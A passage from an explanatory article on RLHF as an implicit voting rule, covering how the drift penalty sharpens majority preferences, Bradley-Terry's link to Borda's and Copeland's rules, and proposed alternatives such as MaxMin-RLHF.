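RLHF, however, also uses the size of the gaps between rewards, because it ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/k), where r is the answer's reward and k is the strength of the penalty for drift. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the error-free raters' choices put A's reward 0.41 above B's. If k is 1, the trained chatbot gives A 60 per cent of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. If k is 0.1, it gives A 98 per cent of the time. Developers typically set k to get good training results, but their choice also affects how often the chatbot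 gives the answer the minority prefers.

### Did anyone choose this voting rule?

Developers adopted Bradley-Terry to estimate scores from noisy data. If there is one true order of quality and raters differ only by mistake, pooling their choices is ordinary statistics. When raters disagree about what is good, using the same calculation also means choosing how to resolve the disagreement, and Rawat describes it as a hidden social welfare function. Nobody seems to have picked Borda's rule for chatbots after comparing it with other rules. The link between Bradley-Terry and Borda was already known, but Siththaranjan and colleagues explained what it meant for RLHF only in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

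Halpern and colleagues note that developers often replace the raters' votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training, treating the minority as noise. A 51 to 49 vote then counts the same as a unanimous one, and the fitted order follows *Copeland's rule*, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by a majority, instead of Borda's rule.

Borda's rule has defenders because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may be what a company wants from a product with many millions of users. Halpern and colleagues report the standard complaint that it rewards blandness. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie, since someone who wants one answer to win can help it by ranking its closest rival lower than they think it deserves.

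Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which follows Copeland's order as far as a weighted sum allows and never overrules a unanimous preference. MaxMin-RLHF trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Rawat observes that several popular variants of DPO, by contrast, mainly change how training runs and do not address whose preferences count.

A developer who chose a voting rule would still have to decide who votes. The raters are often contractors, whose views may differ from those of the people who use the chatbot. With Borda's rule, the developer would also have to justify the pool of answers, because an answer's score depends on which others it is compared with.
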